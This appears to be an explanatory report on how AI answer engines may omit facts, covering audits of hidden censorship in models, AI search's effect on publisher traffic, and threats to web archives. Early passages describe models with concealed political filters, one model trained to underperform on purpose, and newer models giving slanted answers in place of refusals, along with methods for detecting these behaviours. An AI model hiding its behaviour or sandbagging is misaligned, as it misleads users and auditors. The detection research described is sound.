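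The researchers checked the method on Tulu 3, an open-weight model whose makers have published the examples used to train it to refuse. Within 1,000 prompts, the search found 30 or 31 of the model's 36 restricted topics (the paper gives both figures). Asking Tulu 3 to list its restrictions found 28, so the search added little there. It was more useful for a version of DeepSeek-R1 built from Meta's Llama 3.3. Simple questions did not reveal that this model avoided Chinese political subjects, but the search found that it refused to discuss topics including human rights, protests and censorship, which the original Llama discussed.

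Perplexity had tested its "decensored" version of R1 with a fixed set of questions and found no political censorship. After the search exposed the compressed copy's refusals, a Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company was running that copy in its live service. Apparently nobody at the company had known about the filter, so no whistleblower could have exposed it. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

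However, the search records only refusals. If a model answered questions about the port strike fluently but left out the deaths, the software would list the strike as a subject the model discusses. The search also needs a feature that OpenAI, Google and xAI didn't offer to outside programmers at the time.

A newer method ranks groups of prompts by how unusual a model's internal activity is in response to them. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.16. For political subjects, the method scored 0.30 or 0.54 on Qwen2.5, depending on the measure, and only about 0.22 on DeepSeek. It scored up to 0.94 on a model that deliberately performed badly on multiple-choice questions. Censorship in released models therefore seems harder to find than some of the hidden behaviours used to test such methods. To use this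 method, an auditor also needs the model's files and has to include prompts close to the hidden subject.

### When a model stops refusing

A model can refuse fewer questions while its answers become more slanted. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, asked several generations of Alibaba's Qwen 16 questions in Chinese on subjects sensitive to the Communist Party. A Google model then rated the answers from 1 (neutral and informative) to 5 (party talking points that deny established facts).

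| Model | Released | Refusals | Average rating of other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

The newest model would look the most open if judged by refusals alone. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because a single refusal changes a model's rate by about six percentage points. The rating model also rated two of Qwen3.5-9B's short, scripted answers as close to refusals. On a related task, AI raters and a human agreed only 54–57% of the time. The ratings also combine omission with praise and false claims, so they don't measure how many facts the answers left out.

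Many audits still count only refusals. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 3,600 political prompts, built partly from tweets removed or withheld in five countries. It covered only explicit refusals, not omission through selective framing. This is a reasonable choice because refusals are much easier to recognise, but it means that even a large audit can miss omission, the problem that worries critics most.

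Small audits can also find problems that aren't there. Frank compared how often models censored Chinese subjects and similar Western ones, such as Tiananmen Square and the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio. With eight questions of each kind, the Chinese model Kimi K2 appeared to censor the Chinese subjects 88 percentage points more often. With 32 of each, the gap was only 9 points. Real audits often stop after a few dozen questions, although outsiders can in principle test a model endlessly.

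### An auditor has to know what might be missing

More questions would help with that problem, but an auditor also has to ask about the right subjects. Suppose a model omits ten events out of a million, and an auditor picks 1,000 of the million at random. The auditor has about a 1% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰) of asking about any of the omitted events, and would then need a reliable account of that event to notice the omission.

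Researchers are more likely to find omissions when they test subjects they already suspect are filtered. This works well for Tiananmen Square because exiles, historians and foreign reporters have preserved so much evidence about it, but it wouldn't work for a shooting the researchers had never heard of. Comparing many models, as the Ghent researchers did with political figures, can reveal an omitted fact the researchers didn't know, but only if most of the other models mention it.

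Casademunt and colleagues counted how many known facts each censored answer mentioned, but they drew their questions from 12 well-known sensitive subjects. Their list of facts came from another model, GPT-4.1-mini, and included only facts that appeared in at least three of its 20 answers to a question. If GPT-4.1-mini rarely mentioned something, the researchers couldn't count it as missing. Their finding that censored models can often identify their own false answers doesn't solve this problem, because an answer can omit important facts and still be entirely true.

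Even if auditors don't know about the shooting, the surviving dockworkers and the families of the dead do, and any of them could ask a chatbot about the strike. Ordinary users found Grok's instruction, ChatGPT's blocked names and Meta AI's refusal to discuss the attempt on Trump's life, but they could point to a written instruction, an error or a well-known event. A widow in the port city would have to persuade strangers that the shooting happened and that its absence from the answer wasn't an ordinary mistake.

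If a reporter took up the complaint, an auditor could easily test it by asking several chatbots about the strike hundreds of times, in different languages and wordings, and comparing the answers with witnesses' accounts. Audits are much better at confirming a suspicion like this than at raising one.

### Would an answer engine pass on a leak?

Leaks can also reveal facts unrelated to AI. In 2016, newspapers in many countries published stories based on the Panama Papers, 11.5 million files from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that set up offshore companies. Iceland's prime minister stepped down within days. Journalists held powerful people to account by checking the files and reporting what they found to millions of readers. If more readers get their news from AI answers, the effect of a leak will depend partly on whether those answers include it.

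Suppose a police officer leaks the written order to fire on the strikers, and the local newspaper publishes it. The ministry calls the document stolen and possibly forged. An AI company could have good reasons to be careful with such material. Hackers can alter files or release only those that damage one side, and leaked files often contain private information about innocent people. But a rule against using hacked or stolen material might exclude an authentic order along with the forgeries. If the company applied the rule broadly, it might also exclude the newspaper's reporting.

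AI answers could also omit a leak without any such rule. A company might keep a named official out of its answers for fear of defamation claims. News organizations with the staff to verify a large leak may also block AI companies from using their pages, as Reuters, the BBC and *The New York Times* did with Gemini.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, a post about the company's published rules for its models, includes the principle of "avoiding steering users with an agenda". Hiding an authentic leak to protect a government would seem to break this rule. But the principle is too general to settle how a model should handle an authentic document that someone obtained illegally. It is unclear whether any major AI company has a more specific rule, or whether anyone has tested how answer engines treat leaked material.

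A fairly simple test would pair leaked findings that several newspapers had verified with similar findings from court cases or official inquiries that had received about as much coverage. Researchers would then ask general questions and count how often the answers included each finding. If answers mentioned 70% of the official findings and only 40% of the leaked ones, the difference would suggest that the source mattered, provided the pairs were well matched.

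The questions should cover what the leak revealed without naming it. Asking which national leaders have had links to offshore companies would test whether a model gives the Panama Papers' findings to people who have never heard of the leak. Asking what the Panama Papers revealed would test only whether the model will discuss them, and a model could pass that test while leaving their contents out of its other answers.

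## Does AI search take readers and money from the open web?

An auditor checking whether AI answers omitted the deaths at the port would need an independent account to compare them with, such as the local newspaper's report, which costs money to produce. Like much of the open web, the newspaper has relied on an informal exchange with search companies. It lets their crawlers copy its pages for free, and in return search results send it readers, who bring in income by seeing advertisements, subscribing or donating. The search companies benefit too, because they need a steady supply of good pages to list. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, call the relationship "symbiotic".

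An answer engine can use a newspaper's report without sending the newspaper any readers. Critics fear that websites will lose visits and income, publish less, and block the crawlers of companies that give nothing in return. Later answers would then draw on fewer sources.

Many publishers earlier feared that Google News was taking their readers, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, note that most of the evidence pointed the other way. When Google News became unavailable in Spain, visits to Spanish publishers fell. However, Google News mainly showed links that people had to open to read the story, while an AI summary may tell them all they wanted to know.

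### Two experiments on Google's AI features

The strongest evidence about visits comes from *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience* (August 2026), an experiment by Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason, Yakov Bart, Christo Wilson and Danaé Metaxa. Search Engine Journal describes it in detail. The researchers recorded the 1,100 participants' normal activity for three days, then randomly assigned each person to ordinary Google, Google with its AI features hidden, or a week of using AI Mode for every search.

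AI Mode reduced the click-through rate to outside websites by 18.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15.3 to 22.2). The share of participants who clicked through to a news site fell by 12.5 points, to Wikipedia by 9.9 points, and to the discussion forum site Reddit by 21.2 points. People in this group also had about 0.9 fewer search sessions a day, from an average of 4.0, which left websites fewer searches from which to gain visitors.

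Fewer clicks aren't always a bad sign, because a user may stop once the results page has answered the question. *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"* (Lazuk, 2026) explains that this is called "good abandonment". But the people who used AI Mode were less satisfied and felt less in control of their searches. Of the 309 who answered an open-ended question, 47 had trouble reaching particular websites. One wrote that when they entered a site, AI Mode "would tell me about the website instead".

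The AI Mode result overstates the effect of Google's AI on websites at the time, since hardly anyone chose AI Mode for every search. Hiding the AI features tests their current effect more directly, and it raised click-through by 8.8 points. But Google changed its page during the study, which interfered with hiding roughly half the AI Overviews. The 8.8-point figure covers only participants for whom the software worked, so it may have lost some of the benefit of random assignment. The sample was also more left-leaning than the US population.

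Agarwal and Sen's experiment, which ran in January and February 2026, avoids some of these problems. They had 1,065 US participants install a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up the page so that nothing looked missing. According to revised figures in PPC Land, Google produced an overview for about 41% of searches. On those searches, people clicked on ordinary results an average of 0.37 times per search when they saw the overview and 0.62 times when they didn't. That is a drop of about 40% on those searches, or roughly ten fewer website visits for every 100 searches of all kinds.

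The two groups clicked about equally often on searches that produced no overview, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. Most of the lost clicks would have gone to the top three results. Clicks on advertisements didn't change.

Both experiments followed American desktop users, so neither can establish how much any publisher lost overall.

### Visits from ChatGPT

ChatGPT sends people to other websites less often than Google does. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, studied US desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. Users visited an outside site in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google searches. About three-quarters of households that used ChatGPT never followed a recorded link from it during that period. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because many people use ChatGPT to write or calculate and have no reason to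 visit a website. Still, the visits it did produce went less often to sites that depend on advertising, and more often to reference, academic and software sites.

It is less clear whether ChatGPT also takes searches away from Google. An earlier draft of Shi and colleagues' Bocconi working paper reported a 9.4% fall in ordinary searches, but in the November 2026 version they detected no overall change. That version compared people who were already using ChatGPT without an account when they gained access to its web search in February 2025 with people who had used Gemini. Households that had searched little beforehand cut their searches by about 36%. The estimate for heavier searchers was an increase, but it was imprecise.

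### Publishers' own figures

Publishers usually report larger losses than the experiments suggest. VandeHei (July 2026) wrote in *Publishers are losing Google traffic as AI answers replace links* that Google had "basically stopped sending people to websites". VandeHei co-founded the news company Axios, which loses money when search traffic falls and is working with other companies on how to appear in AI answers. The column's figures are less dramatic, with data from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for publishers, showing that visits from Google Search had fallen by 34% in a year.

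Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) had already presented these Chartbeat numbers in March. Over two years, publishers with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day lost 60% of their visits from search engines, medium-sized publishers lost 47%, and large ones 22%. If the port's newspaper is typical of small publishers, it has lost a far larger share of its search visits than a national paper has.

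But search is only one source of readers. Search Engine Land pointed out that total page views in the same data fell just 6% from 2024 to 2025, because more people arrived directly or through messages. Visits from ChatGPT tripled but still made up less than 1% of the total.

DMG Media, which publishes the *Daily Mail*, gave the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) a much more alarming figure in 2025. Its response, *Proposed decision on the CMA’s strategic market status investigation*, reported that 25.2% of ordinary desktop searches led to a click on the *Mail*'s website, compared with 2.8% when an AI Overview appeared, a drop of 89%. The company opposed being made to choose between AI Overviews and search traffic. MediaCat UK's *Publishers paying the price for Google’s metamorphosis* reported a similar estimate from the analytics firm Authoritas, which found that a site previously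 ranked first lost 79% of its traffic when an overview appeared above it. A publishers' group used the Authoritas study in a complaint to the CMA.

These publishers have an interest in showing a large loss, and even honestly reported comparisons of pages with and without overviews can mislead. People who type "Daily Mail" into Google want the website and will probably click on it. People who ask when the clocks change may not click on anything, with or without an overview. If Google shows more overviews for the second kind of search, the gap in click rates will partly reflect what people were looking for. The experiments avoided this problem by removing the overview from searches that would have had one, and they found losses about half as large.

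Some of the losses also began before AI Overviews. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and that the company then cut 21% of its staff. Google launched AI Overviews across the United States in May 2024, about two-thirds of the way through that period. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that direct visits to news sites were falling before May 2024, while visits from search held steady.

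Readers may have moved to social media, or left when they hit a paywall. A weak advertising market could also reduce a publisher's income without changing its traffic. The Chartbeat figures can't separate these causes from AI, because they include no comparison group of publishers unaffected by AI search.

### Wikipedia and Stack Overflow

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared visits from search engines to about 500,000 Wikipedia articles that existed in both English and German. The United States supplies about 40% of the English edition's traffic, so many of that edition's readers could see AI Overviews from May 2024. Most readers of the German edition are in Germany, where Google didn't turn the feature on by default until 2025.

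The average English article received 4,222 search visits a month in the five months before the launch and 3,559 in the eight months after it, a fall of 15.7%. Visits to the German articles fell too, from 624 to 557, or 10.8%. Most of the English decline therefore probably had other causes, such as the time of year. The extra decline in English is what remains after dividing one change by the other:

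1 − (3,559 ÷ 4,222) ÷ (557 ÷ 624) ≈ 5.5%

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million search visits a month. A comparison with French articles gave a loss of 4.8%. Xu and colleagues cite a loss of about 15%, apparently from an earlier version of the study.

The five percent average includes many readers who never saw an overview, because they lived elsewhere or searched for something that didn't produce one. The effect on those who did see one must have been larger. The data also end in December 2024, when AI summaries were less common than they are now.

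Wikipedia also needs some of its readers to become editors. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research finding that, after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, popular new articles that resembled its output lost more readers than other articles did. There was weaker evidence that people also edited them less.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite two studies of Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. The studies found lower participation and fewer new questions after ChatGPT's launch. This matters for the feared loop because a question put to a chatbot in private doesn't become a public page that other programmers or crawlers can find.

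### Google's reply

Google disputes the claim that its AI is depriving websites of traffic. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025) that the company still sends websites billions of clicks a day and that the total had been relatively stable over the previous year. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, argued that AI features lead people to search more, according to MediaPost.

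In principle, more searches could make up for fewer clicks per search. Suppose that AI Overviews appear on 41% of searches and reduce clicks on each from 0.62 to 0.37, as in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, and that all other searches produce 0.62 clicks. Average clicks per search would fall from 0.62 to about 0.52, so people would have to search about 20% more to keep total clicks the same.

The experiments found no such increase. Agarwal and Sen's participants searched about equally often with and without overviews, and Wang's participants had fewer search sessions in AI Mode. Neither experiment lasted long enough to rule out a gradual rise over several years, and Google hasn't published the figures outsiders would need to check its claim. Even if the total stayed stable, news sites could have suffered large losses while shops and forums gained. On click quality, Agarwal and Sen reported in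 ProMarket that the overviews made no measurable difference to how people engaged with the sites they visited.

One trend gives Google some support. AdExchanger reported that the share of searches with AI Overviews that ended without a click fell from over 45% in January 2025 to 38% in October. People may be getting used to opening the links. But Google also changed which searches produced overviews, so the two figures may cover different kinds of searches.

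### Sites that gained

Reddit seems to have benefited from AI Overviews, at least for a time. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) found that AI Overviews increased comments in Reddit communities by about 12%, although AI Mode appears to have undone most of the gain. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest why Reddit fared differently from Wikipedia. Reddit rarely appeared at the top of ordinary results, but it became one of the sources that AI Overviews cite most after it agreed to share data with Google, so the summaries made it easier to find. Wikipedia already appeared near the top, so a summary above it could only push it down.

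A newspaper that used to rank first for news from its own port is probably like Wikipedia, while a small website that used to be on the second page of results and is now cited in an AI answer might be more like Reddit.

Using a chatbot can also lead people to explore more of the web. Search Engine Journal describes a study by Gholami and colleagues of 4,394 US desktop users who visited more distinct websites each week after they started using a chatbot in 2023 or early 2024. The study predates ChatGPT's web search and AI Mode, so it can't show whether this still happens now that chatbots fetch pages for people.

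### Few sites left when Google let them

Until 2026, website owners who objected to AI Overviews had no good way to opt out. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) describes four methods and their drawbacks.

| Method | Keeps pages out of AI Overviews? | Cost in ordinary Google results |
|---|---|---|
| Block Google's search crawler | Yes | Pages disappear or lose their description |
| Forbid Google to show extracts | Yes | Listings lose their description and attract fewer clicks |
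| Block Google-Extended, available since 2023 | No, but it keeps them out of Gemini's training | None |
| Turn on a setting that Google opened to all sites on 31 August 2026 | Yes, and out of AI Mode | None, according to Google |

Google introduced the new setting because of a CMA order on 3 June. The order lets publishers withhold their pages from AI features without a penalty in search. According to the British Copyright Council, Google must also display clear links when it uses a publisher's work in AI results and give the publisher data on how people respond.

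The setting let Liu test whether the old penalty had been keeping unwilling sites in AI Overviews. Only a site's owner can see whether the setting is on, so Liu looked for sites that kept their place in the ordinary results but stopped appearing among an overview's sources. Zyppy, a search consultancy that announced a trial of the setting, fitted this pattern.

Almost nobody else seems to have left. Liu focused on about 22,000 sites that already blocked AI crawlers, since they had the clearest record of refusing AI. After a week, Google was still citing more than 99.5% of the 14,871 sites with enough records to check. By mid-November, the share of uncited sites had not risen among large or small sites. Google was also citing Penske Media and the education company Chegg as often as before, although both had sued it over AI Overviews.

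Liu also followed the same sites on the same search terms before and after the change, and compared them with sites that blocked no AI crawlers. Citations of the typical site that blocked Google-Extended rose by 1.1 percentage points relative to that group, from a base of about 43%. These sites had already been gaining slightly, so the rise may mean little, but a wave of departures would have produced a fall. If the largest sites count in full, the result becomes a fall of 2.6 points. Amazon, PubMed Central and Reddit account for nearly all of that fall, and Google still cites all three. Similar sites that hadn't blocked Google-Extended, such as eBay and Quora, also lost citations, which suggests that Google had changed how it chose sources.

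Eleven weeks is a short time, and a publisher could have withdrawn one section of its site without Liu noticing. The result still weakens the claim that most sites appear in AI Overviews only because Google forced them to. It doesn't show that they are happy with the arrangement, since a site that leaves loses whatever clicks the overview sends it. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) reports that estimate from one trial of the setting.

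A publisher that withdraws on its own also achieves little. If the port's newspaper withdrew, readers would still get an answer without clicking, and that answer would be more likely to omit the deaths. If every news outlet withdrew, the summary might disappear, and readers would then have to visit a news site. Each publisher can therefore gain by staying even if publishers as a group would do better by leaving.

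Sites have been much more willing to refuse AI training, which sends them no visitors. Liu cites research showing that reputable news outlets block AI crawlers several times as often as outlets that spread misinformation. The open web may keep growing while the part that AI companies can freely use gets worse. Sites that block unfamiliar crawlers may also block web archives.

### Courts, regulators and payments

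American courts have so far given publishers little help. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta, who had found that Google illegally monopolised search, declined to order an opt-out for publishers because none of them had testified. "There can be no cure without evidence to support it," he wrote (quoted in Radsch, 2026, *No Cure Without Evidence?*). Radsch, who works at the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly campaign group, argues that the recent experiments now supply that evidence. A district court dismissed the Penske and Chegg lawsuits in 2026, and both companies have appealed.

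The European Commission has been investigating since December 2025 whether Google used publishers' work without letting them refuse, and the Brazilian and Indian authorities are also examining its AI search. In the UK, the CMA has given Google until March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages. A newspaper could then keep its investigations out of AI Overviews but leave its weather page in. DMG Media has asked the CMA for separate figures on AI Overviews and AI Mode, because without them a publisher can't easily tell which one is drawing readers away.

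Licensing would directly replace some of the lost income. Liu cites trade press reports from September 2026 that Google pays about a hundred invited publishers when their work contributes to an AI answer. The publishers' names aren't public, and thousands of smaller sites receive nothing. The right to leave may help some publishers negotiate, since Google has more reason to pay for pages it could lose. A news agency with the only reporter at the docks would be in a stronger position to bargain, but a website whose articles Google could replace with someone else's would not.

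A newspaper that needs an AI company's invitation to get paid may hesitate to investigate that company, just as some newspapers have hesitated to offend a large advertiser.

### Less reporting and hidden omissions

Lost income makes an omission harder to expose if no reporters are left to cover what happened. Suppose the port's newspaper got 40% of its visits from search and lost 60% of those, as Chartbeat's small publishers did. If nothing replaced them and its income fell in proportion, it would lose 24% of its income (0.4 × 0.6). If it had four reporters, it might have to dismiss one. A paper that relied on loyal subscribers would lose less.

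If the dismissed reporter was the one who covered the docks, the ministry's statement might become the only account of the strike. An answer engine could then summarise every available page accurately and still leave out the deaths. There would be no filter for an employee to leak, and comparing several models wouldn't reveal the omission. If the ministry did want to suppress the story, it would also have fewer journalists to intimidate.

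Some evidence suggests that people contribute less when AI uses their work or replaces their audience. Stack Overflow's users asked fewer questions, and Liu cites a study in which photographers whose pictures ended up in an AI training dataset left the photo-sharing platform at a higher rate than others and uploaded less. Neither case involves news. Business Insider's staff cuts do, but we can't tell from them which stories went unreported or how many of the jobs would have survived without AI.

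The traffic studies did not measure undetected omissions. Wang's team counted clicks, as did Agarwal and Sen; Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan counted visits; and Liu counted citations. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) warns that lost traffic could sharply reduce the incentive to report new information, but calls for more causal research on whether AI search displaces publishers' traffic.

To test the link with omissions, researchers could compare towns whose newspapers depended heavily on search before May 2024 with similar towns whose newspapers depended on subscribers. They would list serious local events from court files and inquests, check how many the newspapers reported, and ask several answer engines what had happened in each town. If AI search was making omissions harder to expose, the first group of towns should show a growing number of events that appear in the official files but not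 in the newspapers or the answers. The test would miss deaths that no court or coroner had recorded.

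## Can web archives still provide an independent record?

Suppose the port's newspaper reports three deaths on Monday. On Wednesday, after a call from the interior ministry, an editor changes "three dead" to "several injured" without adding a correction. Readers and answer engines that open the page on Thursday get only the new version.

A web archive, a dated collection of copies of web pages, can expose the change. If an archive's crawler visited on Tuesday, its copy still reports three deaths, and a reader can compare it with the live page to see what the editor altered and roughly when. The newspaper's own back issues are less useful because the editor controls those too. Fortune (2026) noted that publishers can archive their own work, but that an outsider's copy makes it possible to hold them to account when they revise a story.

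The best-known web archive is the Wayback Machine. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library in San Francisco, has been adding to it since 1996. It now contains more than a trillion pages, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

### A boast that disappeared

On 17 July 2014, a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Soon afterwards, a post on a social media page in the name of Igor Girkin, a commander of the pro-Russian separatists, announced that they had just shot down a Ukrainian military transport plane. When it became clear that the wreckage was a passenger jet, the post disappeared, but the Wayback Machine had already copied it.

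The historian Jill Lepore told the story in *The New Yorker* in 2015. The copy existed because, about two weeks earlier, a curator at Stanford University's Hoover Institution had added Girkin's page to a list of sites worth saving. It became widely known because a newspaper editor posted a picture of it on Twitter within hours. The copy is good evidence of what the page contained that afternoon, but it can't establish whether Girkin wrote the post or whether the claim was true.

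Archived pages can also reveal delays in disclosure. *The Internet’s Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (Knibbs, 2026) describes a *USA Today* investigation that used the Wayback Machine and found that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement had been slow to disclose key information about the effects of its detention policies. The newspaper's parent company was blocking the Internet Archive's crawlers at the time.

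### Why publishers block the Internet Archive

Many publishers that had already told AI companies' crawlers to stay away began to worry that the same companies could get their articles from the Internet Archive instead. Reddit was early to act. In August 2025, it said it had caught AI companies taking its data from the Wayback Machine, and it limited the Archive to Reddit's homepage (Willison, 2025, *Reddit will block the Internet Archive*).

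Nieman Lab, a Harvard University publication about journalism, first reported on 28 January 2026 that news publishers were blocking or limiting the Internet Archive. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* quotes the main details. *The New York Times* confirmed that it was "hard blocking" the Archive's crawlers. *The Guardian* kept its articles out of the Archive's APIs and one of the Wayback Machine's search tools, but left its homepages and topic pages available. The *Financial Times* blocks all bots that try to copy its paywalled articles, including the Archive's.

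Nieman Lab's reporters checked the robots.txt files of 1,167 news sites. A website uses this file to list the crawlers it doesn't want and the pages they should not visit. The reporters found 241 sites that disallowed at least one crawler associated with the Archive. About 80% of those sites belonged to USA Today Co., the newspaper chain formerly called Gannett.

*More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026) reports that the number of sites limiting the archive's access had reached 382 by May, including 342 local news sites. Five of the seven largest local newspaper publishers in the United States owned many of the local sites. The sample covered ten countries, but 93% of the sites were American.

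Those figures are a rough guide to how much the Archive has lost. The reporters added crawler names and websites between the two counts, so some of the increase may come from a wider search. Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, told them it doesn't use one of the crawlers on their list, so blocking only that crawler doesn't stop the Archive from copying a site. A robots.txt file is also only a request, which is why the *Times* added technical barriers.

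### Is the publishers' fear justified?

Robert Hahn, *The Guardian*'s head of licensing, called the Internet Archive a good citizen whose work others abuse, according to Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026). His main worry was the API, which would let an AI company download large amounts of organised text. He considered the Wayback Machine "less risky" because its data is messier, according to Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*.

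Publishers also have commercial reasons to block the Internet Archive. Macquarie University's *News sites are locking out the Internet Archive* (2026) points out that they want to sell their back catalogues to AI companies and stop readers from using archived copies to get around paywalls. A newspaper that is losing income from search has even more reason to protect its other sources of income.

Reddit says that AI companies have taken its pages from the Wayback Machine. No news publisher had confirmed to Deck and Tameez that this had happened to its articles, so the campaign group Fight for the Future, which gathered more than 20,000 signatures against the blocks, called the publishers' reason "purely theoretical" in *20,000+ Call on The Atlantic, New York Times, and USA Today* (2026). That overstates the case, because a newspaper would have trouble detecting the copying. The AI company's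 software would visit the Archive's servers and leave no trace on the newspaper's own.

Graham called the concerns "understandable, but unfounded" in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026). He wrote that the Archive limits how fast visitors can download pages and watches for new patterns of copying, and that it was working with publishers on better protection. The Archive is better placed to know whether the concerns are justified, but Graham also has an interest in reassuring publishers. Their fear seems plausible but unproven.

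EFF compares the blocks to a newspaper forbidding libraries to keep copies. It argues that archived pages are often the only reliable record of how a story first appeared, since publishers edit and remove articles, sometimes without saying so. Wikipedia alone links to more than 2.6 million archived news articles. EFF also argues that American copyright law protects archiving, because courts allowed Google to copy whole books to build a searchable index. If that is right, it would help the Archive defend the copies it makes, but newspapers still wouldn't have to let its crawler in.

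The blocks may also bias what survives. Graham repeats a warning from the technology writer Mike Masnick that an archive without trusted publications would be biased against good journalism. In the port example, the newspaper may block the Archive because it sells its articles, while the ministry wants as many people as possible to read its statement. A historian might later find the ministry's account well preserved but none of the reporting that counted the dead.

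### Developments since the summer

The Archive has been looking for ways to preserve local news without conflict. Its blog reports that it held a national summit on the subject in June. In August, Internet Archive staff joined EFF in asking New York's governor to veto the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act, arguing that a law against abusive bots shouldn't block useful ones. Some publishers still welcome archiving. The Wayback Machine provides access to more than 250,000 articles from the online magazine *Salon*, and the Archive has built a separate tool for exploring them.

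In September, after complaints that the Wayback Machine wasn't working properly, the Internet Archive explained that waves of high-volume automated traffic had hit the service and that it had added protections to keep it running. The announcement gives some support to publishers' suspicion that somebody is copying archived pages in bulk, although the traffic may not have come from AI companies. It also suggests that the Archive can't easily block automated traffic without inconveniencing people.

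### Pages that the archive never copied

Even when sites don't block it, an archive misses most of the pages that disappear. Internet Archive's *FAQ Publishers Blocking the Wayback Machine* cites a 2024 Pew Research Center study in which 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later. Across all the years sampled, about a quarter of pages were gone. The Archive's own analysis found that the Wayback Machine had preserved roughly 15% of the vanished pages, or about four of the 25 lost from every 100. Coverage is probably better than this average for newspaper front pages and may be worse for union newsletters.

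An archive can also copy a page at the wrong time. The port newspaper's original report was online for two days. If a crawler visits once a week, at a time unrelated to the edit, it has a 2/7 chance (about 29%) of arriving while the page still mentions the deaths. Otherwise the archive holds only the edited version, which might mislead a careful reader more than having no copy, because it appears to confirm the live page. A crawler that visited every day would have copied the original.

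Some archived copies exist but are hard to reach. Volunteers maintain Archiveteam's *List of websites excluded from the Wayback Machine*. Readers may be unable to open any archived version of a site on that list, even if the Internet Archive's crawlers once collected it.

Web archives don't normally contain chatbot answers either, because their crawlers copy public pages. If ChatGPT mentioned the deaths in March and stopped in April, the Wayback Machine would have no record of the change unless somebody had published the answers.

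### Lawsuits, attacks and power cuts

Web archiving depends heavily on the Internet Archive, which has faced legal disputes over other parts of its collection. Archivarix's *Web Archive in 2026*, a post by a company that rebuilds websites from archived copies, describes two. One led the Archive to remove more than 500,000 books from its online lending library. In the other, record companies sued for $621 million over its digital copies of old gramophone records, and the two sides settled in September 2025 on confidential terms. A large enough bill from a case like these could threaten the whole organisation, including its web archive.

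In October 2024, attackers stole data from the Internet Archive and knocked it offline with a DDoS attack, which floods a website with more requests than it can handle. Warren (2024), in *The Internet Archive is back as a read-only service after cyberattacks*, reported its partial return the following week. People could open old copies of pages but not save new ones, so an editor who quietly changed a story that week was less likely to be caught.

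The Archive also has ordinary physical weaknesses. *My Journey Through San Francisco's Internet Archive* (Hew-Low, 2026) describes a visit to its headquarters, a former church that houses some of its servers. In August, a power cut at one of its data centres took some services offline overnight. None of these incidents is known to have destroyed the web collection, but together they are a good reason to keep copies elsewhere.

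### An archive that altered its copies

Archive.today, which has no connection to the Internet Archive, lets users save copies of web pages. Editors had linked to it almost 700,000 times on English Wikipedia, according to *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026). In January 2026, archive.today began using its visitors' computers to carry out a DDoS attack on a small blog by Jani Patokallio. Wikipedia's editors began debating whether to keep the links.

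Some editors defended archive.today because its copies let readers check Wikipedia's sources, and nobody had shown that it tampered with them. Evidence of tampering emerged on 18 February. Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today* reports that the site's operators had changed copies of another person's blog post, which Patokallio had mentioned when writing about the attack. They had replaced an alias connected with archive.today's operator with Patokallio's name. Two days later, the editors agreed to stop using the site and remove the links.

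The known changes were few and seem to have come from a personal feud, so most of the site's other copies may well be accurate, but a reader can't tell which ones. Someone who used archive.today to prove that the port newspaper had once reported three deaths would now have to answer the objection that the archive might have added the deaths to the article.

### How to prove that a copy hasn't changed

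An archive can answer that objection with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters for a file of any length. Changing "three" to "two" in the newspaper's report would produce a completely different string, and nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

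On Tuesday, the archive copies the page and calculates its hash. Years later, anyone can recalculate the hash from the stored copy. If the two hashes match, the copy has not changed since Tuesday.

But a dishonest archivist could edit the page, calculate a new hash and throw away the old one. To prevent this, the archive has to give the hash to somebody else when it saves the page. A timestamping service, for example, adds the date and a digital signature to the hash, without needing to see the page. If the archivist saves a page on Tuesday and alters it on Friday, they can't get a signature dated Tuesday for the new hash.

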